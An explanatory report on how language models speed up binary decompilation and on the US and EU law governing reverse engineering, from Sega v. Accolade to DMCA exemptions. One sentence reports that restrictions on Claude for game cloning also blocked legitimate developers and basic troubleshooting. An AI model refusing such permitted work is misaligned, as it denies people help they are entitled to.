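# Governing AI-enabled binary decompilation and reverse engineering

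## What decompilation recovers from a program, and whose interests it affects

Decompilation reconstructs readable source code from a program that exists only as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. It is one method of reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Most companies sell software as machine code and do not release the source code, the text their programmers wrote. A buyer can run the program but cannot easily read it, check it for flaws or move it to a new machine.

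*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces decompilation to a decompiler that Maurice Halstead worked on in the 1960s. Decompiling a program used to take months and sometimes years, according to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026). Large language models have made it much faster, so software makers have lost some of the protection that the tedious work gave them. Lawmakers, courts and AI companies now have to decide who may decompile a program, for what purpose, and what they may do with the result.

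### From source code to a binary

Take a game in which players may enter an arena once they reach level 50. In the programming language C, the test might look like this:

```c
/* The arena opens at level 50. */
bool can_enter_arena(int player_level)
{
    return player_level >= 50;
}
```

The first line is a comment, a note for human readers. The word `int` marks the level as a whole number, and `bool` marks the answer as yes or no.

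A compiler turns this text into a binary, a program in machine code, in stages. It parses the text into a tree that represents the program's grammar, converts the tree into a simpler internal language, optimises that, and generates processor instructions, which a linker then joins with the rest of the program into one file. Information is lost along the way. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names, points out that comments go first, because the parser does not carry them into the tree. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists the later losses as the names of variables and functions, much of the information about types, and the structure of loops and conditions, which become jumps from one address to another. A player's record, with its fields for name, level and inventory, may leave no trace except an instruction that reads a number stored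 eight bytes past the start of a block of memory. Optimisation would also often merge a function as small as the arena test into the code that calls it.

A compiled program can retain some names in tables that help programmers find bugs. Companies usually remove those tables before they ship a product, which leaves a stripped binary.

Suppose the arena test survives as a separate function. On an ordinary Linux PC it comes to seven bytes:

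```
83 FF 31    cmp  edi, 49
0F 9F C0    setg al
C3          ret
```

The bytes on the left are in hexadecimal, or base 16, where 31 means three sixteens plus one, or 49. The first instruction compares 49 with the number in `edi`, a storage slot in the processor where the calling code has put the player's level. The second writes a 1 into another slot, `al`, if the level is greater than 49, and a 0 if it is not. The third returns to the caller. The 31 is in the third byte because this form of the comparison instruction ends with the constant, as the encoding table in c9x.me's *x86 Instruction Set Reference* shows.

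The programmer's 50 is gone because compilers often turn "at least 50" into "greater than 49", which is the same test for whole numbers. In *cmp instruction form*, a message to the LLVM compiler project's mailing list, Topper (2021) explained that LLVM's optimiser adjusts the constant so that later steps need not look for two forms of one operation. The last stage of compilation sometimes changes it back.

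### What a disassembler and a decompiler give back

A disassembler turns the left-hand column above into the right-hand one, writing one readable instruction for each machine instruction. It adds no interpretation, but it can make mistakes where a binary mixes data with instructions. A large program has millions of these lines, and few people can follow them for long.

A decompiler goes further. It traces how values move between instructions, works out which jumps make up a loop or a condition, infers types, and prints something that resembles C. For the arena test Ghidra, a widely used open-source decompiler, would print roughly this:

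```c
bool FUN_00101139(int param_1)
{
    return 0x31 < param_1;
}
```

The logic is right, but the names don't help a reader understand it. `FUN_00101139` contains only the function's address in memory, `param_1` is the function's first input, and `0x31` is 49 again, in hexadecimal. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives other typical placeholders, such as `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type. These placeholders are ugly, but they show where the analysis could recover no more.

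Here a language model can help. Text that a program displays to its users survives compilation, because the program needs it. If the calling code shows the message "Reach level 50 to enter the arena" whenever the answer is no, a model that reads both pieces together might write:

```c
bool meets_arena_level(int player_level)
{
    return player_level >= 50;
}
```

This is very close to the original, but the model inferred the names rather than recovering them. The same seven bytes could come from a function that tests whether a customer is at least 50 years old, or from source code that says `player_level > 49`. Because many source texts can compile to the same binary, Shimane and colleagues conclude that decompilation does not in general recover the unique original. The practical goal is readable code that behaves the same way.

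A model can also get the behaviour wrong. If it had written `player_level > 50`, the code would compile, read well, and shut out every player at exactly level 50. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), treat such errors, where the syntax is flawless but the behaviour is subtly altered, as the central weakness of neural decompilers. The reader also no longer sees the placeholders that would have served as a warning.

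The research literature shows the same split as the example, where rules can recover the comparison with 49 but can't recover the name `player_level` from `param_1`. Of the 394 primary studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 277 use classical methods, which are still the main way to recover program logic. The other 117 use machine learning, mostly to recover names, clean up a decompiler's output, or translate a whole binary in one step.

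### Changing a program without its source

Someone who has found the comparison can alter it. Changing the byte from 31 to 63 (hexadecimal for 49 and 99) turns "greater than 49" into "greater than 99", so the arena now opens at level 100. The file stays the same length, and nothing else in it moves. Programmers call this patching a binary, and the edit takes seconds. Most of the work is finding the right byte among millions, and readable output speeds up that search.

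This kind of patching is very limited. The constant in this short instruction is a single signed byte, so it cannot exceed 127. A threshold of 200 needs a longer form of the comparison, which takes six bytes instead of three, and the extra bytes will not fit without disturbing the code that follows. Reconstructed source, which can be edited and recompiled, is much better for changes beyond flipping a test or swapping a number, such as adding widescreen support to a twenty-year-old game.

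Makers who expect their programs to be analysed can obfuscate them, changing them so that they behave the same but are harder to analyse. An obfuscated arena test might double the level, add 7 and check whether the result exceeds 105. The answer is the same for every level a player could reach, but an analyst who searches for a comparison with 49 will not find one. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in an earlier *SoK*, list two related countermeasures: packing, which keeps the real code compressed or encrypted until the program runs, and anti-debugging, which hinders anyone trying to observe the program as it runs. Conventional decompilers perform poorly on obfuscated binaries, according to Kohli and colleagues. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, about its abilities, it also listed obfuscated binaries as a case where it makes "confident-sounding mistakes". A model's account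 of itself is weak evidence, though here it is consistent with the survey.

### Decompilation and its neighbours

The method used to revive an old program matters legally, although news reports tend to call every revival a decompilation. Much depends on what someone copied during the work and how much of the original ends up in the finished product. Since the 1990s, courts and the European Union have allowed decompilation under certain conditions, which do not automatically apply to other methods.

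Ordinary decompilation aims at understanding. Its output need not compile, but the analyst has to copy the binary to produce it, and the output derives from the original. Matching decompilation has the stricter goal of producing source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes with the original compiler and settings. For the arena test, those are the seven bytes above. Both `>= 50` and `> 49` could pass, so a match establishes how the code behaves but not how the programmer worded it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, published in October 2026, describes small volunteer teams spending hours adjusting a single function until it matches. A pass-or-fail check also suits AI agents.

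In static recompilation, a tool translates the binary, instruction by instruction, into code that another machine can run, without anyone having to work out how the program works. For the arena test, it would produce something like "if the value standing in for `edi` exceeds 49, set the value standing in for `al` to 1". The result runs, but it is hardly more readable than disassembly. N64: Recompiled does this for games made for the Nintendo 64, a 1990s console, and Hackaday's *Static Recompilation Brings New Life To N64 Games* (2024) presents it as a possible way around the "massive time investment" of decompiling each game by hand.

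An emulator runs the unmodified program by imitating the machine it was written for. Each time the game reaches `83 FF 31`, the emulator reads those bytes again and does what the old processor would have done. Guadamuz notes that a well-built emulator needs none of the original system's code, since it only has to behave like the hardware. Players still need a copy of the game.

The last method is to rewrite a program from its observed behaviour. A tester walks a level 49 character up to the arena, then a level 50 one, notes what happens, and writes a new level check without looking at the bytes. *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware* (Schaller, 2026) describes doing this for a film scanner that had no Linux driver. Schaller ran the manufacturer's Windows driver in a virtual machine, recorded the USB traffic between driver and scanner, and had Claude work towards a Linux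 driver from the recordings. The first recognisable scan came within hours. Schaller thinks this "should be fine", because the method copies no code and takes only configuration data from the Windows driver. Clean-room reimplementation is the formal version, in which the people or systems writing the new program work from a description and have never seen the old code. It is harder to check that they have never seen it when a model writes the program. Claude told Guadamuz that it cannot always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

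### Four interests, one technique

Interoperability, which means making products work together, is the interest most device owners will recognise. *Teaching Home Assistant to Talk to My Litter Box* (Tulsiani, November 2026) describes connecting an automatic litter box to Home Assistant, a home-automation program, so that cleaning could start when the cat was safely in another room. Copying the phone app's network requests did not work, because each carried a signature that kept changing. So Tulsiani decompiled the app to see how it computed the signature. The relevant code had an obfuscated name, but leftover metadata still contained the original.

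Preservation matters because a game written for a 1990s console becomes unplayable as the consoles wear out, unless someone gets it running on other hardware. TechSpot reports that reconstructions of several games, including the Nintendo 64 game GoldenEye 007, reached major milestones in autumn 2026, and that many such projects have taken five or six years of volunteer work.

Piracy affects companies such as Denuvo, which sells copy protection for games. In September 2026, Denuvo sued a hacker known as Voices38 over patches that target its protection checks in 26 games, VGC reported in *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

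To an outside observer, vulnerability discovery looks much like the litter box project. In *A story of wifi secrets, UART lockdowns and a damaged flash memory*, the security researchers who publish as Adepts of 0xCC (2026) extracted and reverse engineered the firmware (built-in software) of a Eufy home-security hub. They had already taken apart the same maker's doorbell.

One piece of analysis can serve two of these interests at once. In *Reverse Engineering My Coway Air Purifier to Ditch the Cloud*, Goldman (2026) set out to run a household air purifier without the manufacturer's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud* reported that the purifier downloads a certificate over an unencrypted connection, which allows a home server to stand in for Coway's. This gives the owner local control, but a security researcher would see it as a weakness, since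 an intruder on the same network could presumably do the same.

Like the arena test, a licence check makes a comparison that produces a yes or no. An archivist might disable one because the server it contacts closed years ago, while a pirate might disable one in a game that is still on sale. A security engineer might correct a faulty comparison to close a hole before an attacker uses it. All three read the same kind of output and change the same kind of byte, so a rule based only on the technical act would either prohibit the archivist's and engineer's work or allow the pirate's.

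Rules therefore take into account a person's purpose, what they published, and who they are. Tulsiani's purpose, for example, was to let a litter box's owner control it. Publication matters because a patch that stays on one computer does far less damage than one anyone can download, even where the law forbids both. Rules also distinguish a paying owner from a competitor, and a researcher with the maker's permission from a stranger. These circumstances are hard to determine from a request to an AI model. When Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for cloning games, the limits also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*.

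The purpose of decompilation is also open to dispute. Players who want to run Grand Theft Auto VI on a PC, for which it has no release date, can call that interoperability. Landymore (2026) reported in *Grand Theft Auto VI’s Publisher Deeply Concerned About Efforts Reverse Engineer Game* that the chief executive of Take-Two, the game's publisher, told an interviewer that AI reverse engineering of the game was "a creative matter" more than a financial threat. So Take-Two would object even to a port that cost it no sales.

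Several overlapping bodies of law apply. Copyright protects a program's code as written, but not the function it performs, and can cover copies made only for analysis. Bans on circumvention forbid bypassing a digital lock, a technical measure that controls access to a work or copying of it, and can apply even if nothing is copied afterward. Licence terms are contracts between maker and user, and many prohibit reverse engineering, though a court might not enforce the clause. Trade secret law punishes theft and breach of confidence, but in the United States and the European Union it generally lets people study a product they have lawfully acquired. Computer-intrusion law forbids entering other people's machines without permission, so it matters mainly if the purifier's owner goes beyond the device and starts probing Coway's servers.

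## When courts and the European Union allowed decompilation, 1991 to 2024

An analyst who decompiles a program has to copy it, and copyright law reserves copying to the owner. In May 1991 the European Union wrote a specific permission for decompilation into a directive. The United States had no such clause, so in 1992 its judges turned to fair use, a general defence in the copyright statute that excuses some unauthorised copying. Both routes give similar freedom to someone who wants to make two products work together. The main difference is that a licence can take that freedom away in the United States but generally not in the European Union.

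### Atari gets the principle but loses the case

Nintendo's NES console of the 1980s contained a chip running a program called 10NES, and every authorised cartridge held a matching chip. The console would not run any cartridge that did not send the right signal. In 1986 Atari tried and failed to work out the signal, first by monitoring the traffic between the chips and then by stripping the chips with chemicals and reading the code under a microscope. Atari then took a licence that limited it to five new NES games a year.

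In early 1988 Atari's lawyer told the US Copyright Office that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit over 10NES and needed a copy of the program for it. No such lawsuit existed. Atari used the source code it received to correct the errors in its microscope readings, and wrote a program called Rabbit that unlocked the console.

In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (1992), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, ruled that Atari could lawfully strip chips it owned and copy their code in order to understand it, because nobody can observe the code on a chip any other way. The court reasoned that authors should not get patent-like control over an idea by putting it in a form people can't read. But fair use requires an authorised copy, so the defence did not cover any copying that drew on the version Atari got from the Copyright Office.

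Rabbit also contained too much of Nintendo's program. Like 10NES, it shut down after an erroneous message, although it didn't need to do this to unlock the console. It even included equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own cartridge chip in 1987. Atari argued that it might need them for future compatibility, but the court rejected this as speculation and upheld the order that stopped Atari from using the program.

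### Sega and the four factors

Accolade, a small game publisher, behaved better. It wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console but gave up on a licence because Sega insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges, disassembled the games, and compared the printouts to find what they had in common. Its engineers then changed the code, loaded it back and watched what happened. They described the interface in a manual, which Accolade used to adapt its own games. According to Accolade, the manual contained no Sega code at that stage.

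A later version of the console checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A. Accolade therefore added 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code to its games, which were 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes each.

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, first held that intermediate copying, which happens only during analysis and leaves nothing in the finished product, can infringe even if the product itself does not. The court thereby rejected Accolade's broadest argument. The disassembled files, printouts and modified versions were all copies under the statute, so Accolade needed a defence. The court then considered the statute's four fair use factors.

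The first factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Accolade. Accolade was a commercial rival, which counted against it, but it had copied the code only to learn what the console required, and then wrote its own. Most of its games already existed for other machines, so it was not avoiding creative work. The public also gained a wider choice of independently designed games.

The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, also favoured Accolade and was the most important in the court's reasoning. Copyright does not cover a program's function, so anyone may build a game whose arena opens at level 50. A reader of an accounting textbook can see the accounting method on the page and use it without copying the book, but people often can't get at the function of machine code without making a copy. If every such copy infringed, Sega, which had no patent on the console, would control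 functions that Congress had deliberately left free, and it would not have to meet the stricter requirements for a patent.

The third factor is how much the defendant copied. Accolade had copied entire programs, which counted against it, but only slightly because its ultimate use was so limited.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market. Accolade had not tried to replace any particular Sega game, and players usually buy several games. A sports fan might well own both Accolade's *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*. Sega might lose some sales to a new competitor, but the court did not regard that as a harm copyright exists to prevent.

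Three of the four fair use factors favored Accolade, and the court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's ideas and functional elements and the person has a legitimate reason for seeking them. The court rejected two alternatives the trial judge had suggested. Stripping the chips would have produced only a diagram of the same unreadable code. Programmers in a clean room would have needed a specification, which Accolade could write only by disassembling the games.

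The rule has limits. The court left Sega free to sue over the finished games. It also noted that a program's operation is often visible on the screen, in which case an engineer probably doesn't need to disassemble it. The court did not say which reasons other than compatibility are legitimate.

### Connectix and the meaning of "necessary"

Eight years later, a case about Connectix's Virtual Game Station tested how strictly courts would read "the only way". The program let people play Sony PlayStation games on a Macintosh. To build it, Connectix extracted the PlayStation's BIOS, the built-in software that operates the console, and ran it on ordinary computers alongside Connectix's own imitation of the hardware. Its engineers copied the BIOS again every time they started their machines, and disassembled parts of it when observing it run was not enough. The finished product contained none of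 Sony's code.

Sony argued that many of these copies were unnecessary, since Connectix could have disassembled the whole BIOS once and written its own version first. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp* (2000), the Ninth Circuit replied that the method had to be necessary, but each use of it did not. Under Sony's argument, Connectix could have reduced its infringement by leaving its computers on overnight. The judges also rejected the trial court's distinction between studying code, which it thought lawful, and using it to develop a product, since Accolade had done both.

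Connectix's case for fair use was weaker than Accolade's in one way. Accolade sold games that ran on Sega's console, whereas Connectix sold a substitute for Sony's console, and the court accepted that Sony might lose console sales. The court still found that the market factor favoured Connectix. It reasoned that the Virtual Game Station was "modestly transformative" because it was a new program that let people play in new places, and that copyright did not give Sony control over every device that could play its games.

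One Connectix engineer had also downloaded a copy of the BIOS from the internet. The download resembled Atari's tainted copy, but it had played a minimal role, if any. The Ninth Circuit declined to block the product over the download, saying that damages could compensate Sony if the download was infringing.

### Google keeps the interface

The earlier cases were mostly about copies made during development that were left out of the shipped product. Google's Android phone system, however, shipped with about 11,500 lines copied from Java SE, a software platform that Oracle later acquired. Google copied them so that programmers who knew the Java language would find Android familiar.

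These lines were declarations, which name and organise the tasks a programmer can call. To find the larger of 4 and 6, for example, a Java programmer writes `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`. The declaration connects that command to the code that makes the comparison. Google copied the declarations for 37 groups of tasks but wrote its own code to perform those tasks.

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the declarations Google had copied, and held that the copying was fair use. The copied declarations made up 0.4 percent of the 2.86 million lines in the interface and the code behind it. Much of their value came from the effort programmers had put into learning them, and Google had taken only what those programmers needed to apply their skills to a new kind of device.

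Google had not decompiled anything, so the ruling matters here mainly for what someone may do after decompiling. A developer who recovers an interface now has a good argument for reproducing it in a compatible product. The ruling gives less support for copying the code behind the interface, because the Court stressed that Google wrote its own. The majority also cited the Sega and Connectix rulings with approval. Even Justice Thomas, who dissented, accepted that reverse engineering a system for compatibility could be a valid purpose for copying.

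The decision also weakened one of the grounds on which Atari lost. The Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use, quoting a judge's remark that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". Relying on a stolen copy would still be unwise, because the Court did not settle the question and lying to obtain source code is a more serious problem than the failed licence talks that preceded Google's copying.

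### American licences can take the permission away

Fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement, but not to a claim of breach of contract. Harold Bowers sold add-on tools for engineering-design software under a shrink-wrap licence, a set of terms packed with a product that the buyer accepts by using the product. The licence prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, obtained copies of the tools and three months later released a revised product with many of the same features.

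Both products offered "flat" and "cylindric" as options where the engineering standard used "linear" and "circular", and both omitted the same piece of data, which produced an incomplete symbol. A jury awarded Bowers about $1.9 million for copyright infringement and $3.8 million for breach of contract. The trial judge then removed the copyright award because it duplicated the contract award.

In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies, Inc* (2003), the Federal Circuit rejected Baystate's argument that federal copyright law overrides a licence that forbids what fair use allows. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who agree to it, and that people may give up rights that a statute grants them. An earlier court had struck down a ban on all copying of programs, but a state legislature had imposed that ban. The Federal Circuit also gave "reverse engineering" its dictionary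 meaning of studying a product to learn how it works, which, read literally, covers someone who only watches the program run.

Judge Dyk dissented on this point. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Copyright Does Not Preempt Contract Claim* reported his concern that state law could now extensively undermine copyright's protections. He would have enforced a negotiated waiver, but a buyer's only alternative to accepting a shrink-wrap licence is not to buy the product. If every copy carries the same terms, their effect is hard to distinguish from that of the state law that the earlier court had rejected.

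Most academic commentators agreed with Dyk. Gomulkiewicz, defending the decision in *Fostering the Business of Innovation*, points out that courts nevertheless followed the majority. The Federal Circuit applies regional circuit law on such questions, so its ruling was technically a prediction of what another appeals court, the First Circuit, would decide.

Davidson v. Jung (2005) went further, because the defendants had the kind of purpose that had protected Accolade. Blizzard, a game company, ran an online service called Battle.net. Volunteers who disliked its delays and cheating reverse engineered how it communicated with Blizzard's games and wrote a free substitute server called bnetd. The Eighth Circuit, a Midwestern appeals court, held that they had given up any fair-use right to reverse engineer when they clicked to accept terms that banned it. The court also ruled against them under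 the separate law on digital locks.

### What the European directive permits

The European Union adopted its software directive in 1991 and restated it in 2009 as Directive 2009/24/EC, with some provisions renumbered. The directive protects a program's expression but not the ideas behind it, including those behind its interfaces. Two of its articles govern how people may uncover those ideas.

Under Article 5(3), anyone with the right to use a program may observe, study and test how it functions while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to do. They may do this for any purpose, including building a competing program, but the article does not cover decompilation.

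Article 6 covers decompilation, for one purpose: to make an independently created program work with other programs. Copying and translating the code must be indispensable for obtaining the necessary information. Three further conditions apply:

- The person must have a right to use a copy, or act for someone who does.
- The information must not already have been readily available to them.
- They may decompile only the parts of the program that they need for interoperability.

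The article also bars people from using the information for any goal other than interoperability, passing it on unless the new program's interoperability requires it, or using it to make a program whose expression is substantially similar to the original's. Tulsiani could reasonably claim that the litter box project met these conditions, since it needed only the code that computed the app's signature. Posting the whole decompiled app online would be much harder to justify.

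Article 8 voids contract terms that contradict Article 6 or the right to observe in Article 5(3). In Europe, a licence like Bowers's therefore could not stop a customer from decompiling under Article 6.

### Three rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012) tested the right to observe how a program behaves. SAS sold statistical software, and its customers wrote their own scripts in the SAS language. World Programming bought copies of a cheaper learning edition, studied its behavior, and wrote a rival program that could run the same scripts. Nobody showed that World Programming had seen or copied SAS's source code.

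The Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files, because protecting these would let a company monopolise ideas. SAS could not use its licence to stop a customer from studying the program while doing things the licence allowed, even if the customer planned to build a competing product. But the Court warned that the outcome might differ if someone had obtained the code for the language or file format and used it to write similar elements. The ruling therefore protects people who observe a program much more clearly than people who decompile it.

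Top System (2021) concerned repair, which Article 6 does not mention. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used applications that the company Top System had developed. When they malfunctioned, Selor decompiled part of the software to disable a faulty function. Top System argued that decompilation was lawful only for interoperability.

The Court disagreed. Article 5(1) lets a lawful purchaser do what is necessary to use a program for its intended purpose, and expressly includes correcting errors. This covers decompilation, and the purchaser need not meet the conditions of Article 6. The purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires, and may not use the result for anything else. If the purchaser already has access to the source code, decompilation is not necessary. A contract may regulate how errors are corrected, for example by requiring the purchaser to ask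 the supplier first, but it may not rule out correction altogether.

Sony v. Datel (2024) concerned software that Datel sold for the PlayStation Portable. The software changed values in the console's memory while a game was running, but did not alter the game's code. In one racing game, it removed the limits on using a speed boost. Sony argued that this unlawfully altered its program. The Court held that the directive protects source code and machine code, because someone could reproduce the program from them, but not the changing values that a program places in memory as it runs.

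In the arena game, a tool that changes a player's stored level from 10 to 50 opens the arena without changing the program's instructions, so Datel would protect it from a claim under the directive. Datel would not protect a tool that changes the byte 31 to 63, because that alters the machine code itself.

### Connecting, fixing and competing

| Purpose of decompiling | United States | European Union |
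|---|---|---|
| To connect products | Fair use if there is no other way to reach the functional elements, but a licence can forbid it | Lawful under the conditions of Article 6, whatever the licence says |
| To fix errors | No clear rule from the decompilation cases | Lawful for a purchaser as far as necessary; a contract may regulate it but not exclude it |
| To compete | Lawful where a rival needs compatibility and writes its own code; otherwise uncertain | Not lawful as an aim in itself, though a compatible product may compete and anyone entitled to use a program may study its behaviour |

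English courts applied the Court of Justice's ruling and refused to let SAS's licence terms override World Programming's right to observe how the software worked. SAS also sued in North Carolina, where judges enforced the licence's ban on reverse engineering. A jury awarded SAS about $26 million, which was tripled to $79 million under the state's law on unfair trade practices. A federal appeals court upheld the award in 2017.

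American law is least clear on repairing programs. The owner keeps using a repaired program, so it is not an intermediate copy, and the reasoning in Sega v. Accolade fits poorly. Section 117 separately lets the owner of a copy adapt a program when that is an essential step in using it. In Krause v. Titleserv (2005), a federal appeals court in New York applied this to bug fixes. But the provision protects owners, and software companies often say they only license their copies. The Ninth Circuit had also earlier declined to apply section 117 to Accolade's disassembly and printouts.

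The American cases do not settle whether a company may decompile a program solely to compete with it. Accolade and Connectix were competitors, but both also needed compatibility. A company that decompiles a photo editor only to build a better one does not. It could argue that learning unprotected ideas is itself a legitimate reason, and some of the language in Atari's case supports that argument. It is much clearer that Article 6 does not allow decompilation for this purpose.

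### Did the rulings depend on decompilation being hard?

The reasons for allowing decompilation mostly did not depend on how slow or laborious it was. The Ninth Circuit allowed Accolade to disassemble Sega's games because people can't read machine code, and that remains true however quickly a tool translates it. Sega argued that Accolade was taking a free ride on its investment, but the court answered that copyright does not reward effort as such. In Connectix's case, an engineer admitted that disassembly had sometimes been the fastest way to fix a bug rather than the only one. The judges did not object, and said that a rule pushing engineers towards the least efficient method would only waste work.

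The courts gave more weight to the labour that came afterwards. Accolade wrote its own interface code, Connectix wrote its own BIOS, and about 100 Google engineers spent more than three years on Android. This work helped show that the defendants had made something new. If such work also comes to require little effort, defendants may find it harder to argue that they created something new, even though the legal test depends on what someone created and not how long it took.

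Article 6 does not mention the effort decompilation takes either, but that effort probably made its limits easier to follow. When each function took hours to understand, few engineers would decompile more of a program than they needed. A tool that processes the whole program at once removes that restraint without changing the legal limit.

In Bowers v. Baystate, the Federal Circuit remarked that a company might choose to break its licence, learn the unprotected ideas and pay the damages, which could be very small if it had only looked. Cheaper decompilation makes that choice more attractive. Baystate had set aside just two weeks to analyse Bowers's product but ended up owing millions, presumably because it went on to sell a competing product.

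## Bans on breaking digital locks and their exemptions for research and preservation, 1998 to 2026

When Accolade disassembled Sega's games, it needed a defence only for the copying, because no American statute then protected the console's check for the letters S-E-G-A. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 1201, a ban on breaking digital locks, to the copyright statute. Someone who decompiles a program in the United States may now face one claim for copying it and another for breaking a lock. Fair use can excuse the copying, but courts have generally refused to accept it as a defence to breaking the lock.

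### Locks and tools

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A lock qualifies if it normally requires something the owner has authorised, such as a key or a password, to reach the work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the lock, without the owner's permission.

Many binaries have no such lock. If the arena game ships as ordinary machine code, anyone who owns a copy can open the file and find the byte 31, and section 1201 does not apply. But if the publisher encrypts the file and a server releases the key only after checking the purchase, accessing the code without permission is circumvention, even for a player who has paid for the game and only wants to study it.

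The ban on breaking a digital lock applies only if the lock controls access to the work the person reached. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), a printer would not work with toner cartridges that failed an electronic check. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because any owner could read that program straight from the printer's memory.

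Courts disagree about whether a lawful purpose matters. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), a case about remote controls for garage doors, the Federal Circuit required some connection between breaking a digital lock and infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. In California and other western states, a person can therefore violate section 1201 by breaking a digital lock even if everything they do afterwards is lawful.

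Section 1201 separately bans making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying a product or service if its main purpose is to break access locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for breaking them. It also bans tools that defeat locks on copying, but it doesn't forbid individuals from defeating a copying lock themselves.

A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or circumvention tool without proving a loss. Wilful violation for profit is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

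### Three permanent exceptions

Congress wrote several exceptions into the statute, and three of them concern people who analyse software.

Congress intended section 1201(f), on interoperability, to preserve the freedom that Accolade had won. Someone with the right to use a program may break a lock on a particular part of it, but only to find what an independently created program needs to work with it. The information must not already have been readily available to them, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. These conditions closely resemble those in Article 6 of the EU's software directive.

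Section 1201(g) covers research into flaws in encryption. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission first. A court also considers whether the researcher has suitable training or employment, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. The exception is of little use to someone looking for ordinary programming errors, which cause many security flaws.

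Section 1201(j) allows security testing of a computer with its owner's or operator's authorisation. Researchers who buy a camera can authorise their own test. But a court must consider whether they used the results solely to protect the computer's owner, or shared them directly with the developer. A researcher who presents a flaw at a conference, so that other owners can protect themselves, may fall outside the exception. This exception and the one for encryption research also require that the work break no other law.

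### Blizzard's secret handshake

In Davidson v. Jung (2005), the volunteers behind bnetd, a substitute Battle.net server, failed in their defense under section 1201(f). Each copy of a Blizzard game came with a key. When a player went online, the game and Battle.net exchanged messages that Blizzard called a secret handshake, and Battle.net checked that the key was valid and not already in use. The game opened its Battle.net mode only after the key passed both checks.

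Bnetd had to imitate the handshake or the games would not connect to it. It accepted every key because the volunteers had no access to Blizzard's records of valid ones, so people with pirated copies could play on it too.

This was interoperability in the ordinary sense, but the Eighth Circuit held that the volunteers had circumvented a lock and that section 1201(f) did not protect them. It reasoned that the circumvention amounted to infringement because players were freely using unauthorised copies on bnetd.

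That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the statute. The test is whether the analysis itself, or sharing its results, infringes, but the court relied largely on what other people did with the finished server. The decision also left developers in a difficult position, because a compatible server cannot exclude pirates without information that only the original company has, and the company has no duty to provide it.

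In an earlier case, Universal v. Reimerdes (2000), the magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted films on DVD. Its defenders said programmers needed DeCSS to build a DVD player for Linux. The trial judge in New York ruled that none of the three exceptions covered the magazine's publication of the program. The exception for reverse engineering did not apply because the magazine had not done the reverse engineering itself and was not publishing DeCSS solely for interoperability. The magazine had also made no effort to obtain permission for encryption research, and nobody was using DeCSS to test the security of a computer.

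European law leaves more room for compatibility. The software directive requires member states to provide remedies against people who circulate tools whose sole intended purpose is to defeat a program's protection, or who possess them commercially, but it does not ban circumvention itself. A later EU directive, from 2001, bans circumvention for other kinds of work, but its preamble states that it should not prevent circumvention that lawful decompilation requires. In Nintendo v. PC Box (2014), the Court of Justice applied the stricter 2001 directive to video games because they contain graphics and sound as well as software.

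### Temporary permission every three years

Congress expected the American ban to obstruct some lawful uses, so it let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions in a rulemaking held every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, gathers evidence, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and recommends which exemptions to grant.

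Petitioners must show that copyright law probably permits the intended use and that a lock is likely to prevent people from making that use in the next three years. The Librarian weighs factors including the effects on preservation, teaching and research, and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works. The U.S. Copyright Office restated these factors in its June 2026 notice for the next cycle.

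The Librarian exempts "a particular class of works", but the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in its most recent final rule that it may narrow a class by who uses the works and how. Exemptions therefore often cover a museum but not a collector, or a researcher but not a competitor. Every exemption expires after three years. Since the 2018 cycle, the Office has used a quicker procedure to renew exemptions that nobody seriously opposes, but anyone who wants broader terms must make a full case.

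### Security research wins broader terms

In 2015 the Librarian approved the first general exemption for good-faith security research. It covered voting machines, cars, devices made mainly for consumers, and implantable medical devices that no patient was using. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015) reported it as part of a round that also included exemptions for car software and smart televisions. The security research exemption took effect a year later for most devices, to give other federal agencies time to prepare.

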